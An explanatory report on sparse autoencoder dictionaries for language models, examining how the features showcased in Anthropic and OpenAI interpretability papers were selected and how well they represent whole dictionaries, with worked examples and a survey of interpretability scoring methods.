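# How Representative Showcased Features Are of Whole Sparse Dictionaries

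## Sparse dictionaries and the question of representativeness

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into units a person might be able to interpret. The set of units it learns is called a sparse dictionary. Since 2023, the best-known reports have presented these dictionaries through examples, such as units for Arabic script, errors in computer code and the Golden Gate Bridge. Each dictionary contains thousands or millions of units, and researchers chose the examples deliberately, so they may not be typical of the rest.

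### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers called an activation vector. Most current language models are transformers, in which one such vector passes through the whole model, and each layer takes it as input and adds its own output to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each layer also contains simple units, the neurons of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each neuron's activation is a single number.

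The texts that most activate a neuron in a language model often have nothing in common, which limits the obvious approach of interpreting a model one neuron at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a report from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

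The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that researchers take the model to represent, such as "is written in French". Each feature has a direction in activation space, meaning its own mix of neurons. When features outnumber dimensions, some of these directions must overlap, which is tolerable as long as only a few features are present on any one token. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can also be polysemantic when feature directions are perfectly separate, if those directions don't line up with the neurons. Under both accounts, researchers need to look for directions.

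How much clearer the directions are than the neurons is in dispute, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) carries the counterclaim in its title. (The "key-value memories" are the units of the model's own MLP layers.)

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, with $n$ entries, into a much longer list $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ with $M$ entries, nearly all of them zero. The decoder tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from that list:

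$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i) \quad \text{for each } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } M$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Training sets the encoder weights $\mathbf{e}_i$ and offset $c_i$ of every unit, the decoder's offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, and the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, which are the columns of the decoder's weight matrix. The simplest choice for $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the $M$ units is a latent, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its activation on that token. A latent fires when its activation is above zero. Many reports call the units "features". In *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a large open set of dictionaries from Google, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025)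 prefer "latents", to avoid confusing the units an autoencoder has learned with the features the model is thought to contain.

Training pushes down a loss with two terms. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's report on its Claude 3 Sonnet model, used this one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\Big]$$

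The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the activations and is scaled by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researchers choose. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because the autoencoder could otherwise make activations tiny and directions long, and get the same reconstruction with almost no penalty.

In a made-up example of a decomposition, a model has two neurons and a dictionary has four latents, with $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ equal to zero. The activation vector on some token is (4.0, 3.2).

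| Latent | Encoder weights | Offset | Result before ReLU | Activation | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, place names | (1.0, −0.5) | −0.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | (1.0, 0.0) |
| 2, recipes | (−1.0, 1.0) | −0.5 | −1.3 | 0 | (0.0, 1.0) |
| 3, bridges | (0.5, 1.0) | −1.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 4, French text | (−1.0, 0.5) | −0.5 | −2.9 | 0 | (−0.8, 0.6) |

Two latents fire, and the decoder adds their contributions to get 1.5 × (1.0, 0.0) + 4.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.9, 3.2). The squared error is 0.01. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 5.5 = 0.55, so the loss is 0.56. The first neuron's activation is 4.0, of which 2.4 comes from bridges and 1.5 from place names, so someone looking at that neuron alone would see the two mixed together.

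The same vector also equals exactly 4.0 times direction 1 plus 3.2 times direction 2, which would be interpreted as place names and recipes, with no bridge. This decomposition has no error, but its penalty is 0.72, so the one with the bridge has a lower loss. If the penalty only counted how many latents fire, the exact decomposition would have the lower loss, since both use two latents. With more directions than dimensions, there are always many ways to write a vector as a sum, and the training objective helps determine which one the dictionary produces.

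Newer dictionaries directly control how many latents are active. McDougall and colleagues train with a penalty on the number of active latents and an activation function called JumpReLU, which sets a latent's activation to zero when it falls below that latent's own threshold. TopK dictionaries keep only the K largest activations on each token. Both designs partly separate choosing which latents fire from estimating how strongly they fire.

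### Width, sparsity, and latents that never or always fire

The width of a dictionary is its number of latents, four in the invented case. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with widths of 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432. L0 was below 300 in all three, so fewer than one in 100,000 of the largest dictionary's latents was active on a typical token. Open releases are narrower and often sparser. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the download page for one mid-sized model's dictionaries, offers widths from about 16,000 to a million and L0 targets from 10 to 150, and recommends mid-range values for most uses.

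Explained variance measures how much of the activity the dictionary captures. Its complement, the fraction of variance unexplained, divides the reconstruction error by the error of a lazy guess that always predicts the average vector $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}$$

The three Claude dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The latents may therefore miss up to about a third of the variance, and studying them cannot describe that part.

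Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test, about 2% of the smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, leaving about 12 million of its nearly 34 million latents alive. The result depends on the sample size, because a latent that fires once in a hundred million tokens will usually look dead in a sample of ten million.

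Dense latents, at the other extreme, fire on a large share of all tokens, commonly more than 10%. They are hard to interpret from the texts that activate them, and many researchers suspected that they were artifacts of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They deleted the directions that the dense latents covered from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained, and almost no dense latents came back. When they instead deleted the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the dense ones returned, so the density comes from the model. Some dense latents track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, and others make many tokens with the same first letter more or less likely as the next output. McDougall and colleagues, however, eliminated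 every latent above the 10% line by adding a penalty on frequent firing. A dictionary can therefore contain dense latents or lack them depending on how it was trained, and any count of "typical" latents will change accordingly.

### How people inspect a latent

The most common method is to read the text that activates a latent. Researchers run a large body of text through the model, record how strongly the latent fires on each token, and read the passages where it fires most strongly. Templeton and colleagues printed examples from the top 20 passages for each latent they showed and linked to a larger random set of examples.

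The top passages cover only a small part of a latent's activation range, which runs from barely active to its maximum. For example, Arabic text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues fired. That share was 25% among the latent's faintest firings and 98% above an activation of 5, so anyone who read only the strongest passages would think it a nearly perfect Arabic detector. Bricken and colleagues care more about the strong end because large activations have more effect on the model's predictions. They can defend this well for their single-layer model, but they concede that the argument isn't conclusive for bigger models.

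A second source of evidence is a latent's effect on output tokens. Multiplying the latent's direction through the model's output weights gives an approximate score for every token in the vocabulary, showing which tokens the latent makes more or less likely. The Arabic latent mostly promoted Arabic characters and fragments of them. To check the approximation, Bricken and colleagues also ablated the latent by setting it to zero and running the rest of the model. In the passages they display, predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, and the only predictions that improved were of punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. This evidence is somewhat informative because the autoencoder isn't trained on the model's output. It could have learned patterns in the text that the model doesn't use, but the match between the text that activates the latent and the tokens it promotes is evidence against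 that.

Steering goes further, in that researchers force a latent to a chosen value and read what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues held a latent for transit infrastructure at five times its maximum, and the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. They had interpreted the latent from texts where it was active and then intervened on texts where it wasn't, so the interpretation did not guarantee the result.

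Because this work is slow, nobody does it by hand for a million latents, and language models now write most of the descriptions. Neuronpedia is a public website for exploring these dictionaries. Its guide, *SAE Features*, explains that the site shows a latent's top activations to a GPT model and asks it for an explanation. Some explanations also get a score, though what these scores measure is a separate question.

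Neuronpedia is a feature browser, a website with a page for every latent, and it offers search over 50 million latents and other vectors. Each page, or dashboard, lists the top activating texts, the output tokens the latent promotes and suppresses, and the share of tokens on which it fires. Visitors can also enter their own text to see whether the latent responds. One latent is labeled "documentation links and related topics", promotes words such as "Introduction" and "Installation", and fires on 0.006% of tokens, but its page lists no known activations, so visitors have no text to check the label against. The site's search box and its button for jumping to a random latent give very different impressions of a dictionary, because search turns up latents with labels close to what the visitor already had in mind.

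### A few dozen out of millions

Suppose a report on the largest Claude dictionary shows forty latents, or one in 300,000 of those alive. If only one alive latent in ten thousand had a clear meaning, the dictionary would still contain 1,200 clear ones, enough to fill the report thirty times over. The report could show the same forty if nearly every latent were clear, so readers can't tell from the examples what share of the dictionary is clear.

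This report uses four terms, two for kinds of evidence and two for kinds of claim. A curated example is a latent shown because someone searched for it or picked it out. A random-sample audit is an assessment of latents drawn at random from a stated population, with the failures counted. An existence claim says that at least one latent has a given property. A coverage claim is about the whole dictionary or model, such as the share of latents that are interpretable or the share of the model's concepts that have a latent. Bricken and colleagues made both kinds of claim separately. They offered the Arabic latent and a few others as an "existence proof" and argued elsewhere in their report, on different evidence, that the typical latent is interpretable.

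The stated population matters because about two-thirds of the latents in the largest Claude dictionary are dead. If, hypothetically, 70% of the alive latents were interpretable, the share among all latents would be about 25%. Both figures would be correct, but neither would measure how much of the model the dictionary covers, because every latent could be interpretable while most of the model's knowledge had no latent.

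## How the landmark reports chose the features they showed

Researchers found the best-known examples in several ways. They picked some latents because a simple program could check them, and searched for others with prompts written for the purpose. They also ranked latents by their effect on a model's answer, and came across a few while browsing. Each method favors a certain kind of latent. The researchers were mostly open about this in the body of their reports, but less so in the summaries.

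### Latents that a program could check

Bricken and colleagues examined in depth four of the 4,096 latents in a dictionary for their single-layer model. These four respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). The researchers describe them as "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze".

To test a latent, researchers need some independent way to recognize the text it supposedly responds to. Arabic and Hebrew letters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. A DNA sequence looks like a random string of the letters A, C, G and T, and base64 looks like a random string drawn from 64 characters. From each description Bricken and colleagues computed a score, which they call a proxy, for any string of text $s$:

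$$\text{proxy}(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}$$

The numerator is the probability of the string if it comes from, say, a DNA sequence, and the denominator is its probability in the training text as a whole. For example, "GATC" has a probability of 1 in 256 in random DNA. If the tokens that spell it had a combined probability of one in a million in ordinary text, the proxy would be log(3,906), or about 8.3, which is strong evidence for DNA. Bricken and colleagues note that such a formula would be difficult to write for most of the latents they found, such as one for text about fantasy games. The four latents therefore belong to a minority whose meaning is visible in the characters.

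When several latents responded to the same kind of text, the team studied the most active one. Three latents in this dictionary fire on base64, for example, and a second Arabic latent responds to the prefix "al-", which the main one does not respond to. Base64 was already familiar to the team, which had found a base64 neuron in earlier models. A base64 latent appeared so regularly that they used its presence to check that a training run had worked.

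| Latent | What the program looked for | Correlation with the proxy | Correlation with the closest latent from a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | Unicode range | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | Random string of A, C, G, T | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | Unicode range | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | Random string of 64 characters | 0.38 | 0.85 |

Agreement with the proxy varies a lot even among these easy cases. Bricken and colleagues attribute the low base64 figure mostly to the proxy, because it also gives high scores to hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent.

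The last column allows a rare comparison between showcased latents and the rest of their dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer that differed only in its random starting weights, trained a dictionary on it, and looked for the closest match to each latent in the first dictionary. The four showcased latents have matches with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92, compared with a median of 0.72 for the whole dictionary, as one might expect for latents that respond to text as distinctive as DNA. A weaker match doesn't make a latent meaningless, because two dictionaries can divide the same information among their latents differently.

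To support their separate claim about the typical latent, Bricken and colleagues had one author score a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. They also browsed the latents, and thanked colleagues at Anthropic who had joined a "Feature Party" to explore them. Latents for one token in one kind of text were among the most common, but none of the four showcased latents is of that kind. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

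### The Golden Gate Bridge and its neighbors

Templeton and colleagues also opened with four latents. Two came from their largest dictionary and respond to the Golden Gate Bridge and to brain sciences. The other two came from the smallest and respond to tourist attractions and to transit infrastructure. They write that they aim here only to show that interpretable features exist, and that the four are "not intended to be a representative example of all features".

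Scaling Monosemanticity (2024) opens with features that the researchers selected for their straightforward interpretations. A formula can recognize DNA but not a discussion of neuroscience, so they had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well about 1,000 activations of each feature matched its description. They expected the grading to be more reliable when the description was simple. The criterion is close to the one in Towards Monosemanticity (2023), in that the opening features of both reports had to suit the available test.

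There is strong evidence that the Golden Gate Bridge latent represents the bridge. Its strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. When Templeton and colleagues entered the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, this latent had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary. When they held it at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

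In the same report, Templeton and colleagues entered the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and ranked the latents by their activation on the last word. The Golden Gate Bridge latent ranked first, followed by latents for the word "bridge" in several languages, words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The report's opening examples include only the first of these five latents.

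"Scaling Monosemanticity" found other latents by starting from a known one and listing those with the most similar directions. Latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio were close to the Golden Gate Bridge latent, and those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were farther away. This method efficiently finds more latents like the one a researcher already has, so the collection comes to favor latents similar to the first interesting one.

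### Searching with prompts

Templeton and colleagues write that their dictionaries contain too many latents to inspect them all. Their main strategy was to write a prompt about a topic and read the descriptions of the latents it activated most. Language models had written these descriptions, which made the search much faster but also dependent on the descriptions' accuracy.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that a single prompt often gave disappointing results, because the most active latents tended to concern syntax, punctuation, specific words or other details unrelated to the topic. The researchers therefore used a set of prompts and kept only the latents active on all of them. They often added negative prompts on other topics and discarded any latent active on those too. Sometimes they asked a Claude model to write the set, for example by requesting examples of AIs pretending to be good.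 To find latents for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, they removed every latent that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift, since some latents were strongly active on almost any image. In one case they trained a classifier on examples of secure and vulnerable code and used it to find a latent for security vulnerabilities.

The need for these filters suggests that the latents most active on a piece of text often track its surface properties. This is weak evidence about the typical latents in a dictionary, because frequently active latents show up in the results for many prompts. A list of the most active latents is therefore not a fair sample of the dictionary either.

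Filtering can also give a misleading picture of the model. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions about itself and removed the latents that also responded to a similar question about the weather. The remaining latents concerned robots, destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts. The filter kept the latents distinctive to questions about the model's nature and presumably removed many of the others that were active when the model answered them. The researchers gave a different reason for caution, that nobody knows how the model uses these latents. For example, it might use a latent for harmful AI when explaining that it is harmless.

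*Scaling Monosemanticity* cautions readers "not to read too much into the mere existence of such features" as its latents about deception, bias and biological weapons, since a model can know about lies without lying. It does not claim to show that any latent is useful for safety, only that many seem plausibly useful.

To find more sophisticated latents, the researchers searched in computer code, where one can say precisely what is correct. They found one latent for errors in code and another for addition. The addition latent fires on the name of a function that adds numbers, but not when the same name belongs to a function that multiplies. It also fires on a function that only calls another function that adds. When the researchers switched it on in code with no addition, the model responded as if it had been asked to add. This is impressive evidence that one latent is abstract, but the search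 was designed to find such latents.

### Ranking by effect

Templeton and colleagues also selected latents by their influence on a particular answer. They used attribution, which estimates how much the model's preference between two possible next tokens would change if a latent were off. For the prompt *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels*, they compared "sad" with "happy". The attribution of latent $i$ is

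$$a_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\big(\ell_{\text{sad}}-\ell_{\text{happy}}\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the model's score for a token before it converts scores into probabilities. The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}$ describes how the difference between the two scores responds to small changes in the activation vector. A latent gets a high attribution if it is active and its direction pushes toward "sad".

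The two latents with the highest attribution were for a need to be alone and for sadness. Templeton and colleagues also ranked the latents by average activation, excluding those that fired on the start-of-text marker. The latent for needing to be alone again came first, but the next two were for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone". The ranking method therefore affects whether the top latents for the same sentence point to inferred emotions or to particular words.

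In a second prompt, the researchers asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They ablated each active latent in turn and measured the effect on the answer, "Sacramento". The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which look like the steps of the reasoning. Some of these ranked far down the list by activation, with the Lakers latent 70th, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution. Across the two prompts, the effect of ablation had a correlation of about 0.81 with attribution and 0.12 with activation.

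Ranking by effect makes sense because a latent that influences the answer matters more to an explanation than one that is merely active. As a check, the researchers also asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Kobe Bryant and Lakers latents were still at the top, while the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect, as they should. But Templeton and colleagues call the Sacramento prompt "a somewhat cherry-picked example". With other comparison tokens, the method sometimes turned up latents for trivia questions or geography in general. On some other prompts, it mainly found latents for the output or for low-level features of the input, with no interesting steps in between. The researchers don't report how many prompts they tried, so readers can't judge from this example how often the method finds intermediate steps.

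### Latents that OpenAI's researchers came across

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) presented dictionaries for GPT-2 small and GPT-4, the largest of which had 16 million latents and was for GPT-4. Most of the paper is about training methods and measurements. The examples are in an appendix, where the team writes that it "stumbled upon many subjectively interesting latents" during the project.

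"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" lists latents from GPT-2 small for tokens that break a repeating pattern, text inside quotation marks, and copying capitalized phrases. The researchers chose these because they might be part of interesting circuits, meaning groups of components that carry out a computation together. In GPT-4 they "tended to find more complex features", such as latents that respond to one concept in several languages or to algebraic rings, a topic in advanced mathematics.

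In explaining how to find more features, they wrote that "Typical features are not of particular interest". They wrote a prompt by hand, chose next tokens to compare, and sorted the latents by activation times gradient, much as the Anthropic team did. In a GPT-2 dictionary with 131,072 latents, this quickly led them to latents for profanity and for child sexual content. Holding the profanity latent at negative values made the model swear much less, although it still sometimes repeated profanity from the prompt.

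Gao and colleagues were less positive about latents in general, particularly those in GPT-4. Most latents in their GPT-2 small dictionaries seemed interpretable to them even on random activations, but they list as a limitation that a large fraction of random activations, especially in GPT-4, were not yet adequately monosemantic, meaning that they did not fit a single interpretation. They had also found their more complex examples in GPT-4, which is compatible with this limitation because those examples are the ones the researchers noticed.

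One of the three reports also shows a poor case beside a good one. It used simple word patterns to predict when each latent would fire, and 97% of the predicted firings were real for one latent, compared with 6% for the other. The weak result may partly reflect the method, which can only capture very simple patterns. Still, few of the examples in any of the three reports show a poor case.

### Choices made before anyone looked at a latent

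Before researchers searched a dictionary for examples, they had chosen which layer of the model to train it on. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because it took less compute to work with than the MLP layer, it reduced the problem of features spread across several layers, and the middle of the model was "likely to contain interesting, abstract features". Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and one three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small. They wanted a layer with many features that was not yet specialized for predicting the next token. These choices were sensible, but features from a layer chosen for its abstract features are weak evidence of how abstract the model's other layers are. Templeton and colleagues suspected that when attribution found nothing interesting, most of the relevant computation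 happened before or after the layer they had studied.

The training recipes were also chosen in ways that favored interpretable latents across the whole dictionary, including those nobody had looked at. Bricken and colleagues, who published 90 dictionaries, developed their methods using several signals of dictionary quality, including manual inspection of whether the latents seemed interpretable. They had looked for a single measure to replace such judgments but found none that satisfied them. Templeton and colleagues relied mainly on the training loss, because dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents. Interpretability is the purpose of the method, so favoring it isn't a flaw, but even a random sample from one of these dictionaries reflects that tuning.

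After choosing a latent, the researchers had to choose which texts to print. Templeton and colleagues drew on the top 20 passages. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 would fire about 10,000 times in a billion tokens, so 20 passages with one firing each would contain 0.2% of its firings. The rest can look different. For example, the transit latent fires strongly on trains, tunnels and bridges, but its weak activations include mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

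Critics had raised this problem before these reports came out. Bricken and colleagues criticized their own earlier work for concentrating on the texts that activated a neuron most. They point out that many neurons seem to have a single meaning at the top of the activation range but have several lower down. Gao and colleagues warn of an "illusion" of interpretability, a term they take from earlier research on the language model BERT. In their example, a latent fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that predicts firing on every "stop" scores high under one common method because that method gives too little weight to false alarms. They expect this kind of error to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. Anthropic's defense, that strong activations have the most effect, supports the label for those activations but leaves the latent's behavior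 the rest of the time unexplained.

Templeton and colleagues picked all the pictures by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, and state that these images are not a random sample. Their text passages came from two public datasets that contain no conversations in the format people use with Claude, so the passages may not reveal latents specialized for chat.

Demonstrations of steering also involve choosing a strength. Templeton and colleagues found that interesting results usually required values outside a latent's normal range, and that the necessary strength varied by latent. They typically tried values between minus ten and ten times the latent's maximum. Extreme values, such as a hundred times the maximum, typically made the model produce nonsense. A published steering example therefore shows a latent's effect at a strength that someone found to work.

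Templeton and colleagues also compared steering with latents to a simpler method, which takes the difference between the model's activations on a few examples that contain a concept and a few that don't. The simpler method worked about as well in two of seven cases and failed in five. But in all seven, steering with a latent had already succeeded, and one or two examples were enough to find the latent, so the comparison could not have revealed a case where only the simpler method worked. They acknowledge that the simpler method might do as well or better with more examples, and leave a rigorous comparison to future work.

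### What readers could check for themselves

All three teams published much more than they printed, but the material allows different checks.

Bricken and colleagues released a browser with every latent from all 90 dictionaries. Each latent's page shows texts from across its activation range, the output tokens it promotes, and the effect of ablating it. A second view shows every latent active on each token of 25 texts, which avoids choosing latents. Readers can also sort the latents at random, and Bricken and colleagues suggest this as a way to get an unbiased sample and repeat their experiment. Of the three releases, this one makes it easiest to test whether the showcased latents are typical, although it only covers a very small model.

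Even when latents are sorted randomly, the ones readers see depend on which latents are in the list. Neel Nanda, then an outside researcher, trained his own dictionary on a different one-layer model and wrote a comment that Bricken and colleagues published with their report. He found that a significant fraction of the latents were interpretable, which supported their main result. But more than half of all his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder weights. He could not interpret what they had in common. Bricken and colleagues had a smaller group of rare latents than Nanda, and they left it out of their analysis along with the dead latents. The two groups made up 460 of their 4,096 latents, or about 11%.

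For the Claude dictionaries, each printed latent links to a larger random set of examples, drawn from bands evenly spaced between zero and the latent's maximum. Readers can check the top 20 passages against this set, although if most firings are weak, even bands will still overrepresent strong ones. The report also includes an interactive map that places similar latents close together. Readers can use it to explore the latents near one they know, but Templeton and colleagues describe no equivalent of the random sort from 2023. Claude 3 Sonnet is also proprietary, so outsiders cannot run new text through it to see whether a latent responds.

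Gao and colleagues released a viewer for GPT-2 small and GPT-4 that covers the 16-million-latent dictionary. For GPT-2 small, they also released the dictionaries and code, so anyone can pick latents at random, run new text through the model, and test an interpretation on examples that OpenAI did not select. For GPT-4, outsiders can only see what the viewer displays.

### Qualifications missing from the summaries

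Templeton and colleagues write in their introduction that many of the latents they found are multilingual and respond to both text and images. In their list of key results, they omit "many" and write that "the resulting features are highly abstract", which generalizes a claim about some latents to the dictionaries as a whole. Readers of the summary cannot tell that the examples behind this claim came from targeted searches.

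The claims in the body of the report are more modest. The researchers chose the latents for code syntax because they fired on some Python examples. These latents also fired on related programming languages such as Java, but not on more distant ones such as Haskell. Templeton and colleagues suspected that more abstract latents would fire across many programming languages, and had found one example, the latent for code errors. They describe their survey of categories, which includes famous people, countries and positions in lists, as an attempt to illustrate what the dictionaries contain, not a complete account.

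In 2026 Templeton and colleagues released an edition of the report in the format of a conventional paper. Its abstract again describes "the resulting features" as multilingual and multimodal. They acknowledge there that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. The abstract does not mention how they chose the examples, and readers learn only in the section on the first four latents that those are not representative.

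## What counts as an interpretable latent

To find out whether showcased latents are typical, researchers need a test they can run on any latent, including those nobody would choose to showcase. Existing tests measure different things. In some, a person reads the texts that activate a latent and rates how well they fit an interpretation. In others, a language model uses a written explanation to predict where the latent fires, or tries to pick the odd one out among a few passages. The same latent can pass one test and fail another, so a percentage of "interpretable" latents means little unless readers know which test produced it.

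### Ratings by people and models

The annotator who scored a random sample of latents for Bricken and colleagues looked at the texts that activated a latent and the output tokens it promoted, settled on an interpretation, and gave points for five things:

| What the annotator rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit between the interpretation and the strongly activating tokens | 0–5 |
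| Fit between the interpretation and the promoted output tokens | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens did not fit, whether their effects were clearly separate in size from those that did | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because a latent with full marks for its output tokens has no misfit tokens to separate. Bricken and colleagues found latents scoring above 8 "quite interpretable", by their own very subjective standard. A latent that fires on one clear kind of text but promotes unrelated output tokens could still score 11, and so pass without having any sensible effect on the model's output.

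The last row concerns how narrow the interpretation is. In this literature, specificity usually refers instead to how reliably the named concept is present when the latent fires. Templeton and colleagues measured this by having Claude 3 Opus grade activations of their four opening latents. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) asked people to do similar grading on a four-point scale. A passage got 1 if the explanation was unrelated to it, 2 if the explanation was vaguely related, 3 if the explanation was present but incomplete, and 4 if the explanation described the tokens that activated the latent. Such ratings cover only passages where the latent fires. If a latent fires on the word "security" and the explanation is "nouns", every passage fits, although the latent ignores nearly all other nouns.

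### Predicting activations from an explanation

Other tests check an explanation against new text. In simulation, a language model that sees only the explanation guesses how strongly the latent fires on each token of passages that the explanation was not based on. The score is the correlation between the guesses $s_t$ and the true activations $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

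A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation. Bricken and colleagues used a version that compares only the rank order. Claude made 540 guesses for each latent, one for each token in 60 nine-token passages. If it guessed the same value for every token, the correlation could not be computed, and they recorded a zero.

Simulation is expensive because the model has to make a guess for every token. Paulo and colleagues replaced it with yes-or-no questions, arguing that latents fire so rarely that most of what there is to predict is whether a latent fires at all. In detection, a scoring model reads the explanation and several passages, then picks the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scoring model judges whether the latent fires on those tokens. They estimate that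 scoring 100,000 latents with the same mid-sized open model would cost about $600 to $700 with either method and at least $3,600 with simulation.

A hypothetical latent fires on the word "the" in legal documents. The test has 100 cases where the correct answer is yes and 100 where it is no.

| Explanation | Test | Correct yes answers (of 100) | Wrong yes answers (of 100) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
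| The word "the" | Detection | 98 | 70 | 0.64 |
| The word "the" | Fuzzing | 97 | 5 | 0.96 |
| The word "the" in legal text | Detection | 90 | 4 | 0.93 |
| The word "the" in legal text | Fuzzing | 95 | 3 | 0.96 |

The first explanation leaves out the legal context. Its detection accuracy is only (98 + 30) / 200 = 0.64, because 70 of the 100 passages that don't activate the latent contain "the", and the scoring model picks all of them. In fuzzing, the incorrectly marked tokens are chosen at random and only five of them are "the", so the same explanation gets 0.96. Paulo and colleagues note that explanations that name the right token but not the right context do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially for common tokens. They recommend using both methods.

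Half the cases in both tests are positive, a much higher share than in ordinary text. Suppose one passage in 1,000 activates this latent. Among 100,000 passages, the scoring model with the better explanation would find 90 of the 100 that activate it. It would also wrongly pick 4% of the other 99,900, or 3,996 passages, so only about 2% of its picks would be correct. The detection score would still be 0.93.

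Bricken and colleagues saw this effect in real data. Their simulation test contained far more activating passages than random text would. When they reweighted the passages to match random text, many latents' scores fell close to zero. Nearly all the weight was now on passages where the latent did not fire, so even a few false positives greatly lowered an explanation's score. They also note that the reweighted score favors explanations that mostly describe when a latent does not fire. Neither weighting is obviously right, and the choice affects whether the same explanations look good or nearly worthless.

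Paulo and colleagues also compared the automated scores with human ratings of 81 latents on the four-point scale. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. These moderate correlations support using the scores to compare large groups of latents more than to judge any single one.

### Tests that need no explanation

A score can be low because the latent is unclear or because the explainer described a clear latent badly. To separate these causes, Paulo and Belrose (2025) dropped the explanation in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. In their main test, intruder detection, an evaluator sees five short passages, four that activate the latent and one that doesn't, and tries to identify the one that doesn't. The tokens where the latent fires are marked in the four, and random tokens are marked in the fifth. Guessing gives 20% accuracy.

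The researchers tested 56 latents from SmolLM2 135M, a very small open model, and did the human version themselves, averaging 65% accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each latent had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. This is higher than the agreement that Paulo and colleagues found for explanation-based scores, although the people in that comparison were not doing exactly the same task as the models. A variant that takes less compute, using a small model to measure how similar the passages are, was barely better than guessing for most of the activation range.

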